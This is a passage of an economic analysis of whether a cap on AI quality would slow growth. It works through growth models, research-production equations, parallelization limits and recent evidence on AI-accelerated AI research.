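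The supply of hardware is growing too. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, but the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips are better suited to running agents than their raw speed suggests.

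A quality cap might increase the number of AI workers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models has been rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as developers make them larger and have them reason for longer. Under a cap, much of the new hardware that would otherwise go to these expensive models could run more copies of cheaper models that already meet the permitted standard. But a cap could also reduce the number of AI workers, since companies that cannot sell better models may earn less and order fewer chips.

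### Multiplying the growth rates without counting anything twice

The 13-fold fall in price and the 4.6-fold growth in capacity overlap, because better chips both lower prices and raise capacity. Multiplying the two to get 60-fold yearly growth in the number of AI workers would therefore count some of the same improvement twice. Part of the fall in price may also come from sellers accepting smaller profits, which lets a customer buy more work but doesn't increase how much work the world's chips can do.

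| Yearly change | What it measures | What contributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold fall (Roodman and Bye) | Cheapest price of a fixed test score | Software, chips and competition |
| 5 to 10-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues) | Cost of a test at fixed performance | Software, chips and competition |
| About 3-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues) | Same cost, with chip prices and competition removed | Mostly software |
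| 4.6-fold growth (Li) | Capacity to run agents | More chips and better chips, including memory |
| 2.6-fold growth (Li) | Raw computing power | More chips and faster chips |

The safest product follows the formula at the start, with *C* and *c* both in operations. Raw computing power, *C*, grew 2.6-fold. For *c*, Gundlach and colleagues isolate the effect of better algorithms in two steps. They look only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that competition leaves sellers little room for high profits. They then divide out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain is about 3-fold a year, which they interpret as fewer operations for the same result. Together these give:

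2.6 × 3 ≈ 8

At those rates, 100 million AI workers would become about 780 million after one year and around 6 billion after two, with no improvement in quality. This assumes that the same share of chips keeps running them.

Using 4.6 in place of 2.6 would give almost 14 but might count some hardware gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues remove hardware progress using a general trend in chip prices, which may miss the benefits of better memory and so leave some of them in the 3-fold figure. Even the lower product combines measurements from different periods and treats test questions as a stand-in for work, so it is a better guide to the next year than to the next five.

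### What could slow the growth

A model may need some minimum size to do general work. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. In its article on the inference cost burden, Epoch AI expects that a model with too few parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, would lack strong general abilities as an agent no matter how well developers distilled it. If so, the cost of running the smallest adequate model would set a floor on the cost of a competent AI worker. Nobody has established where that floor lies, and better chips would keep lowering it.

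Heavily distilled models also seem to cope badly with situations unlike their training. They do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in price may disappear when an employer needs reliable work. This is a particular problem for the count of 1.9 billion. An operator who replaced each top-model agent with thirty cheap ones might get thirty times as many sessions but much less than thirty times as much acceptable work.

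Physical supply could hold back *C* for longer. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that new capacity surged in 2023 and that the amount sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Each further doubling requires more fast memory, and manufacturers already struggle to make enough. Downing reports that agents' stored context is adding to demand during a worsening memory shortage. Engineers can lower *c* by compressing that context or moving some of it to cheaper storage, and the shortage gives them a strong reason to do so.

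A quality cap could also cover research on efficiency. If it stopped all progress in algorithms, growth in the number of AI workers would fall from about 8-fold a year to between 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold, depending on how much newer chips helped. There is a reasonable case for covering this research, because a training method that lets a small model match last year's large one will often make a large model better too. A regulator worried about developers exceeding the cap might want to restrict both uses of such methods.

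Such a ban would be hard to write because many savings don't depend on making models more capable. Engineers can train a model to reason in fewer words or change how a chip stores text the model has already processed. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy, and in December a later one used 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each token from the later model cost more.

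A ban that allowed ordinary engineering would leave much of this progress in place. Forbidding that engineering would also stop operators from saving electricity. Even under a complete ban, the number of chips could still grow unless the regulator also limited the amount of AI directly.

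## Calculating growth with AI quality held fixed

A quality cap still lets the number of AI workers grow, but the speed of economic growth then depends on what each worker costs and produces. A short calculation can test this by holding technology constant and assuming that no AI worker is better than a person, so that any growth comes only from adding more AI workers.

### When only machines can multiply

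Economists often describe production with an equation called the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^a × *L*^(1−a)

*Y* is a year's output, *L* is the number of workers, and *K* is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment). *A* is technology, or how much an economy can make from given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent *a* is roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In rich countries it is about a third, which is also capital's share of income. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, just as a second factory with the same machines and staff would make as much as the first.

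Suppose each worker in a country produces $150,000 a year using $450,000 of capital, and *a* is 0.35. The country invests 40% of its output each year, and 10% of its capital wears out. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 27%, since 2^0.35 is about 1.27. But it also doubles the wear, so repairs and replacements eventually use up all the investment. That happens at about $700,000 of capital per worker, when each worker produces about $175,000. Output has then risen by 17%, and it stops growing unless technology improves.

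### Workers that money can buy

Now suppose companies can build AI workers for *c* dollars each, and each does as much work as one person. (Here *c* is a price, whereas in the count of AI workers it was an amount of computing power.) The price covers chips, a share of a data centre and, for physical jobs, a robot. It leaves out the cost of training the model, because all the copies share that.

An economy with total wealth *W* can spend some of it on capital and the rest on AI workers. If a share *x* goes to capital, then *K* = *xW* and *L* = (1−*x*)*W*/*c*. Human workers soon become a small part of the workforce, so we can ignore them. Putting these into the production function gives:

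*Y* = *A* × x^a × (1−x)^(1−a) × c^−(1−a) × *W*

Output is highest when *x* equals *a*, so with our numbers 35% of wealth should go to capital and 65% to workers. The equation becomes:

*Y* = *A* × a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) × c^−(1−a) × *W*

*W* now has no exponent, so doubling wealth doubles output however large the economy already is. The diminishing returns have disappeared because investors can add workers along with machines. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a share *d* of wealth wears out each year, then:

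growth = *s* × *Y*/*W* − *d*

None of these terms requires technology to improve or a worker to be better than a person. In their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also conclude that once machines can replace people throughout production, output grows exponentially even with fixed technology.

### A worked example

Keep the figures from the country above and suppose an AI worker costs $30,000. The starting figures imply that *A* is 150,000 / 450,000^0.35, or about 1,576. The terms a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) come to 0.523, and 30,000^0.65 is about 813. So:

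*Y*/*W* = 1,576 × 0.523 / 813 ≈ 1.01

growth = 0.40 × 1.01 − 0.10 ≈ 31% a year

The same result is easier to follow for a single AI worker, which costs $30,000 and uses about $16,000 of other capital, for a total of $46,000. The worker and the other capital together produce about $47,000 a year. Reinvesting 40% of that provides almost $19,000, of which nearly $5,000 replaces what wears out. The remaining $14,000 adds 31% to the original $46,000.

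If an AI worker costs $100,000 instead, *Y*/*W* falls to 0.46 and growth falls to about 9%. This is still several times the usual rate in a rich country, but far short of explosive growth. These figures assume that people reinvest once a year. Continuous reinvestment would raise the 31% figure to about 36%.

The next table changes one input at a time. When *a* changes, *A* also changes so that the economy starts from the same output.

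| Input | Value in the example | Less favourable | Growth | More favourable | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an AI worker | $30,000 | $100,000 | 9% | $10,000 | 73% |
| Share of output reinvested | 40% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 51% |
| Yearly wear | 10% | 30% | 11% | 5% | 36% |
| Capital exponent *a* | 0.35 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.30 | 38% |

A given percentage change in the reinvested share affects growth more than the same percentage change in the cost of an AI worker. But the reinvested share can't exceed 100%, and in most countries it stays within a fairly narrow range. Cost estimates for a human-equivalent AI worker can differ by a factor of ten, so cost is the input to examine most closely.

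Quality also affects the calculation through cost. An AI worker that does half as much as a person is equivalent to a human-level one that costs twice as much, and would lower growth from 31% to 16%. One that does twice as much as a person would raise growth from 31% to 54%. A quality cap therefore reduces growth somewhat. But it still allows the price of a human-level worker to fall, and halving that price has the same effect as doubling the worker's productivity.

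The growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If Bloc A and Bloc B face the same costs and both reinvest 40%, both eventually grow at 31% and Bloc A keeps its fourfold lead. If Bloc B instead reinvests 50%, it grows at 41% and catches up in about 19 years.

### What a human-level worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same calculation for the United States, using a capital exponent of 0.3 and assuming that capital doesn't wear out. They find that growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output reinvested. This threshold is about $15,000 if people reinvest 20% of output, as in many Western countries, and about $40,000 if they reinvest 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

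Erdil and Besiroglu then estimate the cost per worker at around $15,000, assuming that software could match a brain performing 10^15 operations a second. This figure looks too low. It is based on a $30,000 chip that runs at 40% of its top speed for three years and uses $30,000 of electricity. Such a chip could support about 1.6 workers, so each would cost about $37,500 over the three years. The $15,000 figure is closer to the cost of a single year. At $37,500, reinvesting 20% of output gives growth of about 16% before accounting for wear, and reinvesting 40% gives 32%. Erdil and Besiroglu also say that explosive growth looks unlikely at those chip prices if the brain performs ten times as many operations.

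Costs can be lower than this. Suppose a chip and its share of a data centre cost $50,000 and run two agents around the clock, and each agent is productive half the time. Each agent then does the work of 2.1 full-time workers, so a human-equivalent worker costs about $12,000. Physical work is more expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000, excluding computing.

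Falling chip prices help in either case. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the cost of an AI worker that required only computing would fall from $100,000 to $30,000 in a little over four years. Better software could shorten that considerably. But demand might raise costs, because a country that tried to buy hundreds of millions of AI workers at once would drive up the price of chips. So *c* is close to fixed for one company, but not for a whole economy.

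Land and other natural resources would also slow growth, since investment can't easily increase them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. With a 5% share in the worked example, growth would fall from 31% to about 26% once the economy was ten times as wealthy, and to 22% once it was a hundred times as wealthy. With technology frozen, growth would eventually stop, but only after an enormous expansion.

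### When ideas also respond to labour

So far we have held technology, *A*, constant, which assumes that no AI workers do research. If some of them do, technology improves as the workforce grows. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, but doubling technology as well quadruples it. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that such increasing returns can make growth accelerate, provided that more output leads to more of every important input.

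New ideas also get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu account for this with an estimate that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises *A* by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. They show that growth accelerates if 0.32 plus the returns to scale from capital and labour is more than one. Those returns are one if a second identical factory doubles output, but growth still accelerates if they are as low as 0.69.

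To illustrate acceleration, suppose each doubling of output in the worked example eventually improved technology by 25%. Growth would start at 31% a year, then reach about 41% after one doubling, 53% after two and 69% after three. These rates are somewhat too high, because discoveries would lag behind spending on research. If such equations run for long enough, output becomes infinite on a particular date. That can't happen, so the equations are useful only until something they leave out restrains growth, such as a task that AI can't do.

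Economic history offers some support for the idea that numbers alone can accelerate growth. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Human brains hardly changed in that time, so the world economy sped up under something like a natural quality cap. Davidson also cites a study of five regions isolated from one another, which found that regions with larger populations in 10,000 BCE had more advanced technology in 1500.

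Five regions is a small sample, though, and data on ancient economies are poor. It is also hard to explain why growth rose so quickly around the Industrial Revolution with a model in which it accelerates smoothly. Many economists think a one-off change in how societies worked caused this rise, and institutions may matter more than the number of researchers. Davidson therefore finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, and consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy.

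Most economists have not expected explosive growth. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey did not mention advanced AI or ask directly about explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek report that recent data do not yet show growth rising, and that machines still complement human labour more than they replace it.

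A newer model, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), allows for progress in several fields at once. It combines two feedback loops: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. The simulation is based on trends in AI progress, some of which a quality cap would presumably stop, so the six-year figure doesn't directly apply under a cap.

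Growth also depends on where AI workers are allowed to work. If AI automates research but people still have to make the goods, the loop is much weaker. Using a similar estimate of how hard ideas are to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run growth rate of technology would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. A burst of progress could come first, and the AI researchers might use it to automate production. But a rule that kept AI out of factories and offices could slow long-run growth far more than one that only limited its quality.

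### Hanson's machine workers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) studies machines that can replace human labour, and makes several assumptions that hold growth down. It assumes that increasing every input by 1% raises output by only 0.77%, that general technology improves by 1% a year however many researchers there are, and that computers halve in price every two years. It also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready to use at once, both of which speed growth up.

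While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and mostly make human workers more productive. Once they are cheap enough, they take over most human jobs, and the number of machine workers can grow as fast as demand requires. Growth in either period is:

(technology growth + *h* × population growth + *m* × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

Here *h*, *m* and *k* measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital. Hanson sets *k* at 0.5. At first *h* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year with the population growing at 1.5%. When machines can do every human job, *h* falls to zero and *m* rises to 0.27. Computer prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, so growth becomes (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23, or about 45%. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

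If people still insist on human workers for some services, so that *h* falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering *h* from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating.

In the main version, almost all the extra growth comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before the machines arrived. A quality cap would not stop prices from falling, and the cost of AI work of a given quality now falls much faster than Hanson assumed. If it fell threefold a year, the formula would give a doubling time of about six months. This result shows how sensitive the formula is, but it isn't a forecast, because chips wear out and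 take time to build.

The switch to machine workers could itself be quick. In one example, prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22% a year, and people's advantage over machines is three times as large in some jobs as in others. The share of job types done by machines then rises from 25% to 75% in four years.

### Emulated minds

Hanson later applied the same reasoning to brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate its cells, so that the copy thought and behaved like the original. Nobody knows how to do this for a person, but ems are the purest example of human quality in unlimited copies, because an em is only as capable as the person it came from.

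In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that the first em might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Economic growth would speed up because factories could make workers faster than families can raise them, computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster. The forecast requires only that machines do most important mental tasks as well as people, not that they become more intelligent.

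The growth figures are much higher than in the 2001 model. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) suggests that an em economy might double in a month, a week or less. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects monthly doubling to last only a year or two before something else changes.

These figures rely heavily on a historical pattern. Hanson estimates that farming made growth about 250 times faster and that industry made it about 60 times faster again, then supposes that the next transition will be similar. Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third. Monthly doubling also looks doubtful under the constant-technology calculation, because it would require AI workers that cost about $280 each and used only about $150 of other capital. Hanson's eighteen-month estimate is more defensible because it follows from stated assumptions that a reader can change.

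### What a quality cap would remove

| Model | What happens to technology | Growth | What a quality cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant technology | Stays the same | 31% at $30,000 per worker, 9% at $100,000 | Extra output from workers better than people |
| Increasing returns (Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu) | Improves as research grows | Accelerates, potentially past 30% | Discoveries that need better-than-human researchers |
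| Hanson's machine workers | Improves steadily, with computers halving in price every two years | Rises from 4.3% to 45% | Very little, if computers keep getting cheaper |
| Hanson's emulated minds | Improves faster as computer use grows | Doubling in a month or less | Nothing, unless the cap also limits speed |

The case for a cap is strongest in the increasing-returns model. Tadepalli finds that greater capability raises the limit on what automated research labour can achieve. If capability stops improving while AI still can't do some essential research tasks, people have to do them, and growth slows as human labour becomes the limiting factor. A cap at the level of the median person could have this effect, but one at the level of a skilled professional might leave few such tasks. Even then, researchers might still get in one another's way as their numbers grew.

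The constant-technology model is the best place to start when assessing a proposal. It relies on the fewest guesses, and a proposal that allows 30% growth without any new ideas is unlikely to keep change slow unless something else holds growth back. The increasing-returns model then shows how much growth research could add. Hanson's model is most useful for testing a cap that also covers progress in chips and software.

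### Mistakes to avoid

The amount of work AI does can grow much faster than GDP, which values goods and services at their prices. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI systems in use grew about 39-fold a year. Spending grew more slowly than output because the price of a given amount of AI output fell about 16-fold a year, and 39 / 16 is roughly 2.4, which is a rise of about 140%.

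Even the spending figure overstates the direct effect on GDP, because businesses use most AI output to make other things and GDP counts only the final products. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that better test scores may not bring equal gains in economic value. Treating 39-fold growth as GDP growth in an economic model would give an absurd result.

GDP can also miss real change. *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* describes a hypothetical life-extending pill that goes on sale at a very low price. The pill adds little to GDP directly and wipes out much of the healthcare industry, so measured output might even fall. Erdil and Besiroglu think statisticians would be unlikely to miss explosive growth altogether, because past GDP estimates have been fairly accurate. They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively whatever happened to GDP. Those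 physical quantities matter more than GDP for how a cap would affect the balance of power.

Growth also depends on how much of AI workers' output people reinvest, and it would be wrong to assume they will reinvest all of it. In the worked example, full reinvestment would raise growth from 31% to 91% a year, but nobody would consume anything. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore examines when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour are enough to pay for further automation. Trammell and Korinek explain that saving could rise or fall. Income would shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more, but some of those owners are retired people who prefer to spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which a single AI company uses its revenue to buy more chips. Any revenue the company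 pays out to shareholders is not available for that.

Finally, growth could be much faster in the first few years than in the long run. The worked example assumes the best possible split between capital and workers, but the country starts with far too much capital for its workforce. If it put all its investment into AI workers at first, output would grow by 97% in the first year, 63% in the second and 45% in the third, then growth would slow towards 31%.

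No real economy could do this, because it would need two new AI workers for every human worker in the first year. In the United States that would be more than 300 million AI workers, well above the earlier upper estimate of about 170 million agents running on top models worldwide.

Delays can also lower growth for much longer than a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if investment takes a few years to respond to savings, growth might be only about 60% of what the simple model gives. They consider this reduction small compared with the other uncertainties, but it can determine whether growth is explosive. Adding an average delay of two and a half years to the worked example, with 10% wear, lowers growth from 31% to about 18%. For the first few years under a cap, an assessor should therefore work out growth year by year, starting from the number of AI workers that chip makers and power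 companies can support.

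## Whether more researchers can replace better ones

Research is where a quality cap is most likely to slow change, because many average researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional one. How much the cap would slow research depends on how much extra researchers contribute, which economists model with a standard equation.

### The equation for producing ideas

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a common version:

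growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI software can mean how much useful work a chip does. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work. At 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve technology half as fast once it has improved fourfold.

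Now suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. When better software doubles the work each chip does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than one. If *r* is less than one, the added researchers can't fully make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows.

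Estimates of *r* vary a lot. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change. Epoch AI estimates *r* for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above one. Epoch AI's median estimates for four other kinds of software are above one but rely on very little data. Tadepalli puts the equivalent figure for the efficiency of AI models at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 0.32 for the whole US economy.

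The next table shows what these values would mean if λ were 0.5, the number of chips stayed the same and the first doubling of efficiency took six months.

| Value of *r* | Where it comes from | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | US economy | About 380 years |
| 0.45 | AI efficiency, low end | About 23 years |
| 0.83 | Chess software | 11 months |
| 1.07 | AI efficiency, central estimate | 5 months |
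| 2.52 | AI efficiency, high end | 4 weeks |

Ten doublings would multiply the number of AI researchers by about a thousand, and would take about four and a half years if *r* is 1.07 or seven years if it is 0.83. Whether *r* is just above or just below one determines whether progress eventually runs away, but makes much less difference to the first decade.

### More workers of the same quality

This feedback loop can run under a quality cap because it doesn't require any researcher to get better. If a company's 10,000 AI researchers find a way to halve the computing power each one uses, the same chips can run 20,000 researchers of the same quality.

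In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) must also assume that intelligence keeps rising with the effective computing power used in training if the AI is to become more intelligent as well as more numerous. A quality cap would break that link without affecting the growth in the number of AIs.

The loop would run into trouble if the cap left some essential research tasks to people. With the central assumptions of Tadepalli's model, the most research effort that people and AI could supply together is

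1 / (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^2.56

times what the people could supply alone. If AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is about 6 times. If it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370 times. A cap that left AI able to do only half of research would therefore be a tight limit, but one that left it able to do nine-tenths might make little difference for years.

Tadepalli also simulated the loop 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in 80% of the runs, so the paper suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. That counts against a quality cap, which would allow most efficiency gains. However, the model counts improvements at tasks AI already does as efficiency gains, and a strict task-by-task cap would prevent some of those. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use,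 and it doesn't apply once AI can do every research task.

### How far researchers can divide the work

In the standard equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even when λ is less than one and each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

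The *parallelization limit* is the most research effort that a field can usefully absorb at once. It depends on how well researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises the limit for computer-based research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. Automation could reverse that, because the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the tools for organising them improve.

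The outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the standard equation gives the right answer.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself, progress still accelerates without end, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automating research may increase the growth rate once without making it go on increasing.

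Part of the limit comes from the *serial depth* of experiments, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Training an AI model takes a very large number of these steps. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but to finish any one of them sooner it needs better technology, such as faster chips.

Suppose a project requires ten rounds of work, each with a week of experiments run on computers, followed by three 40-hour weeks of thought. A human researcher finishes in 40 weeks, or 280 days. An AI worker that thinks at human speed but never stops does each round's 120 hours of thought in five days, so it finishes the project in 120 days. Even if thousands of copies could divide the thinking perfectly, the experiments would still take 70 days, so the project could go at most four times as fast as it would with the human. A better researcher might choose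 experiments well enough to need only five rounds. A quality cap rules that out, but a large team with enough chips could get some of the same benefit by trying many alternatives in each round.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy dismisses the same promising idea, adding more copies won't get it explored. Trammell suggests that this could be a problem even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

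These problems might become less severe with AI researchers. Engineers can alter neural networks much more easily than brains, so Trammell expects AI teams to eventually think in more varied ways than human teams. New copies of an AI also start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the parallelization limit a lot at once, but raising it further would take more research.

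Trammell treats smarter AI as a way to speed up research that is separate from adding more researchers. A quality cap would rule out smarter researchers but still allow more of them, and the parallelization limit restricts how much adding more can help. A company that could no longer make use of extra copies could build better ones if there were no cap, but under a cap it would have to find better ways to organise the copies it had. This is a good reason to expect a quality cap to slow research more than it slows, say, bookkeeping, where two offices can do twice as much work as one.

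But nobody knows how high the limit is. It might already be close for some problems, or far above any number of AI researchers the world could run this decade. Trammell has no doubt that automation will greatly accelerate innovation in many fields before the limit matters.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing smaller experiments. If it is below one, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits how fast research can go, even if more researchers are added.

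Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of their response implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, yet companies spent an increasing share of their money on them, as one would expect if the experiments were essential. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that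 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The feedback loop depends heavily on which of the two estimates is right. If the elasticity is above one, progress with a fixed supply of chips still accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the elasticity is below one, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

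Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, but the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies responded as those experiments became more expensive. The first estimate is also fragile, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

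A few months earlier, the research organisation Forethought had answered a simpler version of the objection, in which critics took an elasticity of about 0.7 from manufacturing. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited researchers and no additional chips, giving researchers and computing power equal weight.

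| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Forethought finds a maximum below ten implausible, because researchers could save computing power in so many ways, such as stopping unpromising experiments early. It thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would slow the early stages of the feedback loop only a little but could well stop it later.

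Some of Forethought's reasons don't apply under a quality cap. One is that AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous, which the manufacturing figures don't account for. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. A cap at the level of the median professional would rule out that gain. Forethought also bases its view of the maximum speed-up partly on the much better ideas superintelligent researchers would have, so the maximum under a cap should be lower.

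A quality cap might strengthen another of Forethought's arguments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Forethought replies that such experiments became much scarcer over the past decade, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were essential. Under a cap, the sceptics' objection would be much weaker, because the best permitted models would stay at the same ability and experiments on them would need less computing power every year. The cap could therefore ease the shortage of computing power for the research that makes AI workers cheaper and more numerous.

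Other sciences may depend less on chips and more on laboratories or patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Extra researchers might therefore help software design much more than cancer treatment, even if they are equally good at both.

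### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best outside evidence on an AI company's own research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

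METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this well, because METR had to leave out most of its most informative evidence at Anthropic's request.

The share of the acceleration due to AI is also in dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this extra computing power cuts AI's share to less than half. The argument uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In this model, doubling research labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling the speed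 of progress without more computing power takes 3.5 times as much labour.

OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of research tasks they completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

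In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to speed up by less because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If deciding what to try next is the scarce skill, a thousand more agents running experiments would add little.

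All these models are uncapped, and they became better as well as more numerous over the period. A cap set at the level of OpenAI's agents in March would have blocked much of the improvement since then. The evidence shows that AI can speed up AI research when quality and quantity rise together, but we can't infer from it how much of the speedup would remain if only quantity rose.

A research note from METR (2026) lists several ways the acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

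### How to tell when extra researchers stop helping

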